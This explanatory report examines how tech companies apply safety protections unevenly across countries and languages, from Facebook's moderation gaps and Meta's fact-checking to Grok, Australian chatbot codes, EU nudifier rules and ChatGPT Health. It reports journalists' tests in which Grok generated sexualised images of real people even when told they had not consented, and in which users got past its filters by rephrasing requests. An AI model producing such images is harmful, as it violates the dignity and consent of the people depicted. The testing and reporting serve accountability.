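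OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, on a tool that reads clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Patients whose clinicians had it did not report significantly better recovery.

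A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study, a step that a consumer launch such as ChatGPT Health doesn't need. As in the disputed drug trials, the control group got the clinics' usual care, but unlike in those trials, nobody went without a treatment already known to work. It isn't clear that weaker rules drew OpenAI to Nairobi. American law exempts some software from FDA review if it advises clinicians and they can check the reasons for its advice, so a similar study might have been possible in the United States.

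## Social media: moderation spending by country and language

Much of the work of protecting a social network's users begins after launch and continues as long as people post. By 2021 Facebook had more than 2.8 billion monthly users writing in over 160 languages, and its managers had to decide how much moderation to give each country and language.

Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the Facebook Papers, thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the American authorities in 2021. Seventeen American news organisations worked together on redacted copies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), which reprinted the Washington Post's findings. A Facebook spokeswoman objected that these findings relied on selected documents taken out of context. Casey Newton, who read hundreds of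 pages for Platformer's *The tier list*, also warned that journalists were inclined to believe the worst about Facebook. But he worried most about how unequally the company (now Meta) spread its moderation around the world.

### What the 87% figure measures

People who cite the papers often give the figure 87% but disagree about what it measures. Rochefort and Rogoff, in *Cross-checking Facebook*, describe it as the share of Facebook's budget for fighting misinformation that went to the United States. Haugen told senators that she believed 87% of the spending to fight misinformation went to English, the language of about 9% of users (Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*). The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) quotes The Atlantic's version, which measures staff hours rather than spending and puts 13% of them outside the United States.

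The correct unit for the 87% figure is hours. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, gives the full measurement. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours labelling and removing misinformation, and 13% of those hours concerned places outside the United States. The other 87%, nearly 2.8 million hours, went on American content. The Wall Street Journal first published the figure in September 2021, and Haugen credited the Journal when she gave the senators her version from memory. Crisis Group also repeats Haugen's version as though it were a separate finding.

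The figure therefore measures work by country. It doesn't measure total spending, which also includes software, or work by language. A false post in Spanish from Texas would presumably count towards the 87%, and one in English from Lagos towards the 13%. The figure also covers only misinformation, so it doesn't show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech or terrorism.

Americans made up about 10% of Facebook's daily users, according to Rochefort and Rogoff, so Facebook spent roughly 60 times as many hours on misinformation per American user as per user elsewhere. The gap may have been smaller in other years, because 2020 was an American presidential election year. The Washington Post found another 2020 summary, in which 84% of the effort against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the "Rest of World". That would make the gap about 47 to one. The second figure comes from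 the same election year, but it makes it less likely that the first was an error in a single document.

The "Rest of World" included France and Italy as well as India, so the neglected users weren't only in poor countries. Facebook did by far the most work per user to look for false posts in the United States, although it was a less regulated market for this safeguard. No federal law required the work, and Section 230, an American statute, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

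Haugen said this was because Facebook "invests more in users who make them more money". At the same hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that Facebook had reported advertising revenue of $51.58 per user in the United States and Canada for a single quarter. But Facebook also had more to fear from American politicians and journalists than from those of most other countries, so the difference in hours could reflect revenue, scrutiny or both.

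### How Facebook finds a harmful post

Facebook finds harmful posts through user reports and classifiers, each built to detect violations of a specific rule, such as the ban on hate speech. Moderators then review the posts that need a closer look.

A classifier for English hate speech may miss hate speech in Amharic or a false rumour about an election. Facebook employees wrote that it typically took a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement in a country after the company made it a priority. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported that in Afghanistan the company lacked even a list of local slurs, so it couldn't build filters to catch the worst posts.

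In places where Facebook has no classifier, it depends much more on users to report harmful posts, but reporting was often hardest in those places. Facebook hadn't translated its pages on hate speech into Dari or Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages. A Reuters report republished by TechCentral found that Facebook offered menus in more than 110 languages but lacked its rules in about half of them. Until 2020, a fault also kept the text accompanying some reported photos and videos out of the review system, so a moderator could miss a death threat in a caption.

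In May 2019 Facebook announced that it would add hurdles for users reporting hate speech and automatically close some reports about posts that few people had seen. It did this partly because of its budget and partly because moderators found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and could make better use of their time by looking for serious cases themselves. This made sense in English, where software could help them look, but in languages without a classifier it weakened Facebook's main way of learning about hateful posts.

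Classifiers were a weak protection even where they existed. Facebook said in 2020 that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found 95% before any user reported it. Its own researchers estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of all hate speech on the site. Rochefort and Rogoff point out that these figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the 95% leaves out everything Facebook missed. The classifier that Amharic speakers lacked in 2020 would therefore have caught some of the hate speech, but probably not most of it.

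### The missing classifiers

The Reuters report sets many of the gaps that employees described beside the company's replies.

| Language | What employees wrote | Facebook's reply in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | No misinformation classifier in 2020 | It had hired people who could review Burmese |
| Oromo and Amharic | No hate speech classifier in 2020 | Its software now detected hate speech in both |
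| Hindi and Bengali | For lack of classifiers, much anti-Muslim content went unflagged | Hate speech classifiers since 2018 (Hindi) and 2020 (Bengali); classifiers for incitement since 2021 |
| Urdu and Pashto | No classifiers for problematic content in 2021 | A hate speech classifier in Urdu but not in Pashto |
| Arabic dialects | Few or no moderators from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf | It had invested in staff but had more to do |

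The two accounts of the Hindi and Bengali classifiers seem to conflict. The employees' document is undated, though a person familiar with the papers placed it in 2021. The employees may have meant the incitement classifiers, which Facebook added that year, or thought the existing classifiers were too weak to count.

Gaps in language coverage also caused problems outside conflict zones. Many Filipinos work as domestic servants in the Middle East, and Facebook's engineers struggled to detect their reports of abuse by employers because the company couldn't flag words in Tagalog.

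Haugen told *60 Minutes* that building safety systems for each new language costs at least as much as it did for English or French, while each new language brings fewer customers. A classifier, unlike a team of moderators, costs about the same however many people it protects. A hypothetical classifier costing $3 million a year would cost 3 cents per speaker for a language with 100 million speakers and $3 per speaker for a language with one million.

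By that reasoning, Facebook should have covered Amharic and Oromo fairly early. They have more than 57 million and 40 million speakers respectively (Poynter, 2025), so the same classifier would cost 5 to 8 cents per speaker. The number of speakers alone is a poor explanation for why Facebook got to them so late, though many speakers don't use Facebook and those who do probably bring in far less revenue than Americans.

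### Myanmar and Ethiopia

United Nations experts investigated the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. They concluded in 2018 that people had widely used Facebook to spread hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook acknowledged that it should have done more to stop people using its platform to incite violence. A former employee told Reuters that the UN findings led the company to add staff in vulnerable countries. Two years later, Facebook still had no misinformation classifier in Burmese.

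Facebook's managers almost certainly knew about the problem. In 2020 an employee reviewing how the company identified abuse reported "significant gaps" in countries at risk of violence, especially Myanmar and Ethiopia. That November, war broke out between Ethiopia's government and forces from the Tigray region. Within a year the war had killed thousands of people and displaced more than two million.

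In October 2021, Reuters found Amharic posts on Facebook that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death. Facebook said it could by then detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo. Haugen likewise said the company's safety systems covered two of the six languages she counted in Ethiopia. Facebook told Reuters it had hired people to review content in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, but did not mention any software for detecting hate speech in it.

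It is much harder to show how much violence better moderation would have prevented. The worst attacks on the Rohingya took place in 2017, so the lack of a Burmese classifier in 2020 can't by itself explain them. A Harvard study that Poynter describes found that gaps in automated moderation had let hate speech spread in Amharic and Burmese. This makes it plausible that Facebook worsened both conflicts, but many of the people inciting violence also had armies and other media.

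Haugen's preferred remedy was for Facebook to make users open a link before sharing it, or to change how it ranked posts so that inflammatory ones spread more slowly. These changes would have protected Tigrinya speakers as much as English speakers, because they don't require software that can interpret the language of a post.

According to Haugen, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considered a list of such measures in April 2020. She said he refused to change one part of the ranking, even if the change applied only to countries at risk of violence, if it would lower a metric of how much users interacted. Facebook later made the change for posts about health and civic matters, but it had to recognise those posts first, and Haugen said it missed most of them.

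### How Facebook ranked countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, where staff would monitor the network continuously from "war rooms". Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, with similar resources but less help with enforcing the rules. A third tier of 22 countries had no war rooms. Everywhere else, Facebook would act on election material only if moderators passed it up to the responsible team.

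India and Brazil probably ranked above Germany because of their huge numbers of users and the risk of unrest, since revenue per user would not have put them there. But the complaints about Hindi and Bengali suggest that a high rank didn't guarantee good protection. By December 2020, Facebook was using a different list and had placed language experts in six of ten "tier one" countries and in no tier two countries.

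Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended this kind of ranking to Platformer. She said it followed United Nations principles under which companies should consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Some ranking is reasonable because no company can do everything at once, but Facebook told Reuters that it decided where to use AI based on market size as well as a country's risks. The principles Sissons cited support giving priority to a large market because more people may be at risk there, but not because it brings in more money.

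Two former employees said Facebook considered "existing laws", along with unrest, ethnic violence and the number of users, when it listed countries at risk. They didn't say whether a strict law moved a country up or down the list.

### What Meta says it covers

In 2021 Facebook said that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages and that its software looked for hate speech in more than 50. It also said it dealt with abuse as forcefully abroad as at home. By 2025 it claimed to detect hate speech in more than 100 languages, according to Poynter. These languages probably cover most of its users, since most people speak one of the biggest languages.

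But a language can be on the list and still have poor protection. Haugen told British lawmakers that most supported languages got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets", TIME reported. Facebook wouldn't tell Reuters whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language, or how many countries lacked a working hate speech classifier. When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked which five languages its American users encountered most, Facebook (2021) said it was "unable to provide this information at this time". EU law now requires large platforms to publish their moderator numbers for each official EU language, but this doesn't cover languages such as Amharic or Swahili.

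Outside evidence suggests Meta's counts make its moderation look better than it is. James Okong'o, who spent six years countering disinformation in Africa, wrote in Poynter that Meta's filters often failed in Swahili, Amharic and Oromo, among other languages. For more than three years, his team at the news agency AFP asked the company for better ways to flag harmful posts in these languages, without much success.

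An Ethiopian journalist told Okong'o that, in Amharic and Oromo, Meta's tool for finding posts to fact-check mostly produced rumours and claims too vague to check, and rarely anything about the war. The journalist had watched the tool since 2021. These accounts come from people who work against disinformation and want Meta to spend more on it, so they can't replace a measured error rate. But they describe a weakness that Meta's own employees had already reported.

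Spanish offers a better comparison, because neither scarce training data nor poverty is likely to explain weak moderation in it. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of digital text, and more than 40 million of its speakers live in the United States, Facebook's richest market. Avaaz, a campaign group, found that 70% of the Spanish misinformation it examined on Facebook had no warning label, compared with 29% of the English misinformation. The Harvard study also found a gap, with 49% of English posts flagged and 21% of Spanish ones.

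### Removing too much

A company with poor language coverage can also take down posts that break no rule. Meta machine-translated some posts into English before moderating them. According to an internal document cited by Poynter, bad translations could cause Meta to remove harmless posts as well as leave harmful ones up. In one study, English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged them very differently from native Mandarin speakers.

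People can exploit this weakness. According to MPR News, groups supporting Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, aggressively reported his opponents' posts so that Facebook would remove them. A moderator who knows the dialect and the politics is much more likely to recognise such a campaign. Since most hate speech reports turned out to be unfounded, a company that removed every post reported as hate speech would silence many people who had done nothing wrong.

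The number of posts removed is a bad measure of how well moderation protects a country's users. If Facebook removed twice as many Arabic posts next year, Arabic speakers could be safer, have more of their lawful posts removed, or both.

### The end of American fact-checking

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States but keep it in other countries. Under the programme, Meta's software identifies suspicious posts, partly from user reports and comments that express disbelief. Independent fact-checkers choose what to review and rate its accuracy. Meta adds a notice to false posts and near-identical copies, and shows them to fewer people. It also restricts accounts that repeatedly share such posts.

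Americans instead got Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. Meta planned to improve it in the United States before taking it to other countries. In August 2026, Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* still said that, "Outside the United States", the company reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers rated false. In it, Meta still promised to remove some misinformation everywhere, such as false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

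The 87% figure therefore describes a system that Meta has since partly dismantled, and any use of it for the present needs that caveat. Facebook had also withdrawn protections from Americans earlier, when it lifted many of the measures it had introduced to calm the platform around the 2020 election. When it tried to restore them, a mob was already storming the Capitol.

The change is evidence against simple explanations based on money or language. The United States was Meta's richest market, so if revenue alone determined safeguards, it should have been the last to lose fact-checkers. Language doesn't explain the change either, because Meta kept using fact-checkers in other English-speaking countries. Political pressure is a plausible cause, because Donald Trump returned to office that month and many Republicans regarded fact-checking as censorship. If so, scrutiny in a company's main market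 can lead it to remove safeguards as well as add them.

Meta dropped fact-checkers in the United States, where, as campaigners against double standards can point out, no law required them. But it kept them in many other countries that had no such law either. The EU requires large platforms to reduce risks to public debate, which may help explain why Meta kept fact-checkers in Europe, but not why it kept them in Kenya.

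The single-product view explains this case poorly, because Meta deliberately created a separate version for the United States. This was easy because fact-checkers already worked country by country. If Meta extends Community Notes worldwide and drops its remaining fact-checkers, it will again offer one product everywhere, but based on the American model rather than the European one.

The episode offers little support for the access view, because Americans could use Facebook with or without fact-checkers. Whether they are worse off depends on how well Community Notes works and how often the fact-checkers or Meta's software made mistakes.

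Users in Kenya and Tanzania now have a fact-checking protection that Americans have lost, at least on paper. In Swahili, it depends heavily on fact-checkers who look for harmful posts themselves. One East African fact-checker told Okong'o that she regularly searches Facebook groups because the platforms often fail to find such posts.

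## AI safeguards switched on where the law demands them

A company can vary a chatbot's filters between countries at least as easily as Meta can vary its fact-checking. In January 2026 X, Elon Musk's social network, announced two limits on the images its chatbot Grok would make of real people, one of which applied only where the law forbade such images. Companies rarely say so openly that their product differs between markets.

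### Grok's two restrictions

Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok, which X users can instruct in public posts. From late December 2025, many users told it to turn other people's photographs into sexualised images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that the Grok account posted about 6,700 such images an hour over a 24-hour period.

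LBC, a British radio station, quotes Musk as saying that Grok's "operating principle" is to "obey the laws of any given country or state". Campaigners against double standards complain about companies that do only this. xAI's stated policy goes further. The company later told a court that it forbids users to make nude deepfakes of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026).

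The company first responded to the scandal on 9 January by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers, regardless of location. Subscribers' card details would in theory make them easier to identify. Fortune (2026) reported that regulators, experts and victims said this didn't solve the problem. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, announced an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, and later that day X published its two new measures.

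X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both for the Grok account and for the version of Grok built into X.

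Some news reports treated the two measures as one. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, describes the editing limit as dependent on local law. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes the two measures and describes the editing limit as worldwide. The distinction matters to people in countries with no law on the subject, who should have gained from the first measure but not the second.

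X didn't say which countries the second measure covered. Quartz wrote that by geoblocking the images, the company had conceded that Grok could make them and that the limit might depend on where a user connected from.

X may have treated editing differently because the victims were people whose own photographs had been altered. The bad publicity would have continued as long as users anywhere could alter such photographs, which makes it less worthwhile to switch on a safeguard only in some places.

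### What testers found afterwards

The morning after the announcement, the AP found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis. These findings don't prove that X broke its promise, because the measures were much narrower than they sounded. The editing measure covered only the Grok account, and California may not have been one of the places where X considered the images illegal.

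Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK ran a larger test on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round successes, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts this could be chance.

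The reporters also put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law might cover. The images they requested may therefore have been legal in much of the United States, yet three American companies refused to make them. As with Tata and Maruti in India, companies under the same law made different choices, so the lack of a law can't by itself explain why Grok complied.

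British law did not guarantee a refusal either. People in Britain who create sexualised images of others without consent can face prosecution, but Grok repeatedly sexualised a photograph of a London reporter's colleague after the reporter said the colleague would hate it. The published totals combine the two countries, so they don't show whether Grok refused more often in one of them.

WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes a small test in the UK and the US. Reporters used free accounts on Grok's website, and in both countries it removed the clothing from two pictures of men. The only difference WIRED noticed was that the British app first asked for the user's year of birth, which doesn't count as age assurance.

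TechSpot reports that when users in Britain asked Grok on X to undress people, it replied that it couldn't generate that kind of image, and that X attributed the restriction to a British law against such deepfakes. But The Verge, a technology news site, found that users in Britain could still use free accounts to get sexualised edits of real women, often by rephrasing the request.

These tests show a clearer difference between parts of the product than between countries. Reuters found that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing the images, but the chatbot still made them in private. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, told WIRED that Grok's website let him generate nudity that Grok on X refused to make. X had dealt first with the part of Grok that everyone could see, which is consistent with worrying mainly about its reputation.

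None of the tests shows whether the geoblock itself worked. Reuters, WIRED and The Verge mostly asked for edits, which X said it had stopped for everyone, at least through the Grok account. The AP's bikini pictures from California come closest, but checking the geoblock would have required sending the same request that morning from a country where the images were illegal. X's statement is therefore good evidence that the company was willing to make protection depend on local law, but much weaker evidence that users in stricter countries were safer.

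### Malaysia, Indonesia and the regulators

The Independent reports that Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, restored access after X's announcement. It doesn't mention whether Indonesia did. These countries probably bring X far less revenue than the United States, and under the single-product view, markets of that size have little influence. But Britain, the EU and California were pressing X in the same week, so it's impossible to say how much the blocks contributed to the announcement.

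Malaysia and the Philippines also lifted their blocks quickly. Reuters was still getting sexualised images in the US and the UK at the end of January, but it had no testers in Kuala Lumpur or Manila. A government that restores access because of a company's announcement needs to check that the safeguard works in its own country.

California ordered xAI on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to the company to ask how it planned to prevent them. The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit material. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November over safeguards they called inadequate, according to Outlook India's *'Weak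 Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act should already have helped, because it makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks that their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of the three annual reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. When Vergnolle wrote, more than ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, there was still no outcome.

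She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small couldn't have protected anyone well, in Germany or in Indonesia. If the small team was the main problem, the gap between countries mattered less than the weak protection Grok's users had everywhere.

### Australia's codes for chatbots

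Australia gave companies a date to prepare for, whereas Grok's restrictions were a hurried response to a scandal. Australia's codes on age-restricted material, which also cover extreme violence and eating disorders, took effect for chatbots on 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, a companion chatbot can comply by either ceasing to produce sexually explicit and similar material or using age assurance and producing it only for adults. It must also offer information about crisis and mental health services.

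A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Its reporters asked each chatbot for restricted material and for its moderation policy, read the published terms and contacted the companies. The Star's *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) gives the results:

- Nine had age assurance or had announced plans for it.
- Eleven filtered the material for all users or planned to block Australians from the service.
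- Thirty had taken no apparent steps.

Large assistants generally did better than companion chatbots. Most of them, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, had begun to introduce age assurance or filters for all users. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had neither measure in place or planned, and one-sixth didn't publish the email address for complaints that the codes require. Grok had no age assurance or text filters, though the codes did not yet require them.

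The middle group of eleven combines filters that also protect users abroad with blocks that affect only Australians. Some of the filters may be older than the codes or unrelated to them. The nine products with age assurance may not have it because of the codes either. OpenAI, for instance, was introducing ChatGPT's age prediction in many countries anyway. We therefore can't tell from the review how many companies changed a product because of Australian law.

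The review also measured preparation rather than compliance, since any company could still act in the last week. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters that they planned to comply but gave no details. A second review would be needed to show how many of the 30 complied.

### What four companion services changed

eSafety has published much more detail about Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025 and adds changes that the companies reported later.

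| Company | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age assurance | Australia |
| Character.AI | No more open-ended chat for under-18s | eSafety confirms it for Australia; Reuters reports it without naming a country |
| Chai | No free access, so users must subscribe to chat | Australia |
| Chai | Redirects some harmful requests as users type them; improved system for user reports | No country given |
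| Nomi | Hidden instruction in every companion to reject child abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm | Apparently everywhere |
| Nomi | More age assurance promised | No country given |
| Chub AI | Blocked explicit companions from July 2025 and the whole service from 1 October 2025 | Australia |

The clearest local changes are to who can use a service. Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026", the day before the codes took effect. That timing is close to what the double-standard view predicts. A paywall is a crude safeguard for children. It keeps out many teenagers, but it also keeps out adults who can't pay and lets in a child with access to a parent's card.

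Character.AI already had a separate version for under-18s, with a more cautious model, stricter filters and fewer characters. But without meaningful age checks, a fourteen-year-old could get the adult version by entering a false birth date. Adding age assurance in Australia made the other safeguards more likely to reach the children they were meant for. A child in a country without the age checks could still get around all of them.

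Nomi's hidden instruction is the opposite case. The company has seven employees and would gain nothing from maintaining a separate version of its companions without it. A question from eSafety, the Australian regulator, may therefore have made the product a little safer for users in other countries, such as Peru, although Nomi didn't tell eSafety that it added the instruction because of the question.

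### Chub AI's withdrawal

eSafety's press release lists Chub AI's withdrawal among the changes that came after its formal notices. The full report gives a different order. Chub AI geoblocked Australia on 1 October 2025, and eSafety sent the notices on 16 October. The notice can't have caused a withdrawal that came first, though eSafety says the company made its decision while the regulator was engaging with services about child safety.

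Before Chub AI left Australia, it hid explicit companions from users there, starting in July 2025. People who searched for some of these companions saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

This is unusually direct evidence that the law caused the restriction. The company named the law as its reason, and the restriction applied only to Australia, a rich English-speaking country, so neither language nor revenue could explain it. The message also included instructions for getting around the restriction, so a determined teenager could soon have done so.

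Chub AI's departure from Australia directly affected few children. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 0.4% had ever used Chub AI, which would be about 10,000 children nationally. That estimate rests on roughly eight respondents, so the true number could easily be half or double. Chub AI also reported making no changes as a result of its own red-teaming during the period eSafety examined. Losing the product was probably a gain for Australian children, but Chub AI reported no improvements for its remaining users.

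HammerAI, another companion service, told Reuters that it would block Australia "initially". Small companies may often prefer this, because a geoblock takes little work and gives them time to decide whether age checks are worth the expense.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Most of the largest "nudification" sites stayed available in the EU when its ban took effect on 2 December. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, in an audit for the news site Indicator, could open nine of the ten most-visited sites from Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total, so they would have lost substantial traffic by withdrawing.

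The sites mostly responded to the law with checkboxes and pop-up warnings that ask users to confirm they have consent. The ban allows such images if the person shown has given informed and explicit consent, but a box ticked by the uploader is no evidence that this person has consented at all.

Mantzarlis and Shultz didn't want to use a real person's photograph, so they tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture. None rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites therefore probably lacked strong filters, but the test doesn't prove that they were breaking the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the figure wasn't a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or create a legal way to test them with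 pictures that volunteers donate.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's open-weight models and run them without Alibaba's involvement. A law that made Alibaba add safeguards to its next model would do little about copies that deployers already have.

The audit didn't compare the EU with a country that has no ban. If the sites behave the same way in both places, Europeans have so far gained a legal right but no extra protection.

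### Switching, changing, leaving or ignoring

A company that faces a new national rule can turn on the required safeguard only in that country, change the product for everyone, withdraw, or ignore the rule. Of these, only changing the product for everyone makes it safer for people elsewhere.

Companies can switch on safeguards for very small markets too, as a dispute between xAI and Minnesota shows. In May 2026 the state banned tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people. Lawmakers had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), and companies faced a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI sued five days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August, and said in its complaint that it would have to limit its services for users in Minnesota.

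Minnesota's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replied that any financial harm to xAI would be minor because the company could adjust its tool. The two sides disagreed about almost everything else, but both assumed that xAI could offer Minnesotans a different product from other Americans. If a location-based switch is practical for a state of fewer than six million people, it's practical for most countries, and a government should ask for evidence when a company says otherwise.

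xAI also made an argument that supporters of the access view would recognise. It said Minnesotans would lose satire, restored family photographs and other harmless edits. It has an interest in saying so, but a company that risks half a million dollars for each mistake does have a reason to block too much.

Developers seem most likely to change a product for everyone when a second version isn't worth the trouble, as with Nomi's instruction, or when the harm is embarrassing wherever it happens, as with Grok's public edits. Neither reason depends much on how strict the law is. A country that wants to improve a product worldwide may therefore achieve more by publishing its findings, as eSafety did, than by raising its fines.

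Regulators often have the most trouble reaching the companies that ignore their rules. Even a very large fine doesn't deter a business that the regulator can't find or that has no money in the country. eSafety has therefore said it could act against the app stores and search engines that people use to reach such services. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the nudification sites relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google.

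Pressure on these intermediaries can work, but it tends to change what they do only in the places that apply it. In February 2026 Apple announced that it would use "reasonable methods" to keep minors from downloading adult apps in Australia and other places that were introducing age restrictions. A child in a country without such a rule can use the same App Store without that check.

xAI chose to fight Minnesota's law in court. A district judge twice refused to block it, but on 2 October an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI maintains that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. For now, Minnesotans have to rely on those protections, as do people in countries that never passed a law.

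## AI products launched first where rules are lighter

A company that expects trouble from a strict law can launch its product somewhere else first. People there use it before the company has learned from its mistakes, but they also get any benefit months or years before everyone else. Whether that benefit justifies the risk depends partly on whether the people who might get hurt are the ones using the product. Someone who connects their medical records to a chatbot has at least chosen to use it, unlike a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving test car.

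### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users, who could connect apps such as Apple Health and ask about their own data. Only Americans could also connect medical records. OpenAI limited the trial to people outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). It gave no reason, but Farrant, in *OpenAI launches dedicated ChatGPT Health feature with medical record integrations*, pointed to the stricter health and data rules in those countries.

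OpenAI promised the early users more privacy than ordinary ChatGPT offered. Health was a separate space with its own memory, and nothing from it would carry over into other chats. Health data got extra encryption, connected apps had to pass an additional security review, and OpenAI would not train its foundation models on Health conversations.

American critics replied that the law required little of this. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not consumer apps, and Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't call the product HIPAA compliant. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made the same point in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, adding that the US has no general privacy law, so "it's up to each company to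 set the rules" for health data. Some states have their own rules, and OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* cites laws in Washington state and Nevada. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish a company for breaking a privacy promise, but this protects users less if the company changes the promise first.

OpenAI did change its promises. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the launch to all American adults on 23 July, it dropped the separate space. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any chat, asking permission first by default. It still promised not to train on those chats, whatever the user's settings. In September it loosened the default for new connections from asking each time to allowing "low-risk actions". The no-training promise was still on OpenAI's help page *Health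 in ChatGPT* in early November.

By 19 November OpenAI had withdrawn part of that promise too. It still doesn't train on the synced records, but it may train on conversations that refer to them unless the user has turned model training off. OpenAI staff said in April that ChatGPT has training on by default, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). For example, OpenAI may train on an American's conversation about what their HIV test result means, but not on the synced result.

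This is what Crawford warned about, and it happened within four months of the national launch. The GDPR gives health data special protection, so OpenAI would probably have needed users' explicit consent to make the same change in the EU.

In early December Health was still available only in the United States, according to the current version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. In January the company had planned to open it to all users "in the coming weeks". People in Kenya or Brazil could join the trial's waiting list but can't use the released product. If light rules were enough to attract a launch, Health should have reached many more countries by now. The United States also has hospitals whose records OpenAI can connect through a partner company, and users who probably bring in more revenue.

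Europe's rules probably did keep the product out, but its protections could still have been offered there. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis compares it with similar products from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity, all launched in the US in the first three months of 2026. He argues that connecting medical records creates the legal difficulty in Europe, under the GDPR and possibly under the EU's rules on medical devices and high-risk AI. A private space for health questions would create no new obstacle. The companies could have offered that space worldwide and added the records later where the law allowed. Instead, Europeans kept asking ChatGPT about their symptoms under its ordinary settings.

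That argument was good in the spring but has weakened since. New American users no longer get the separate space or the full promise on training, so the main thing Europeans now lack is the feature itself.

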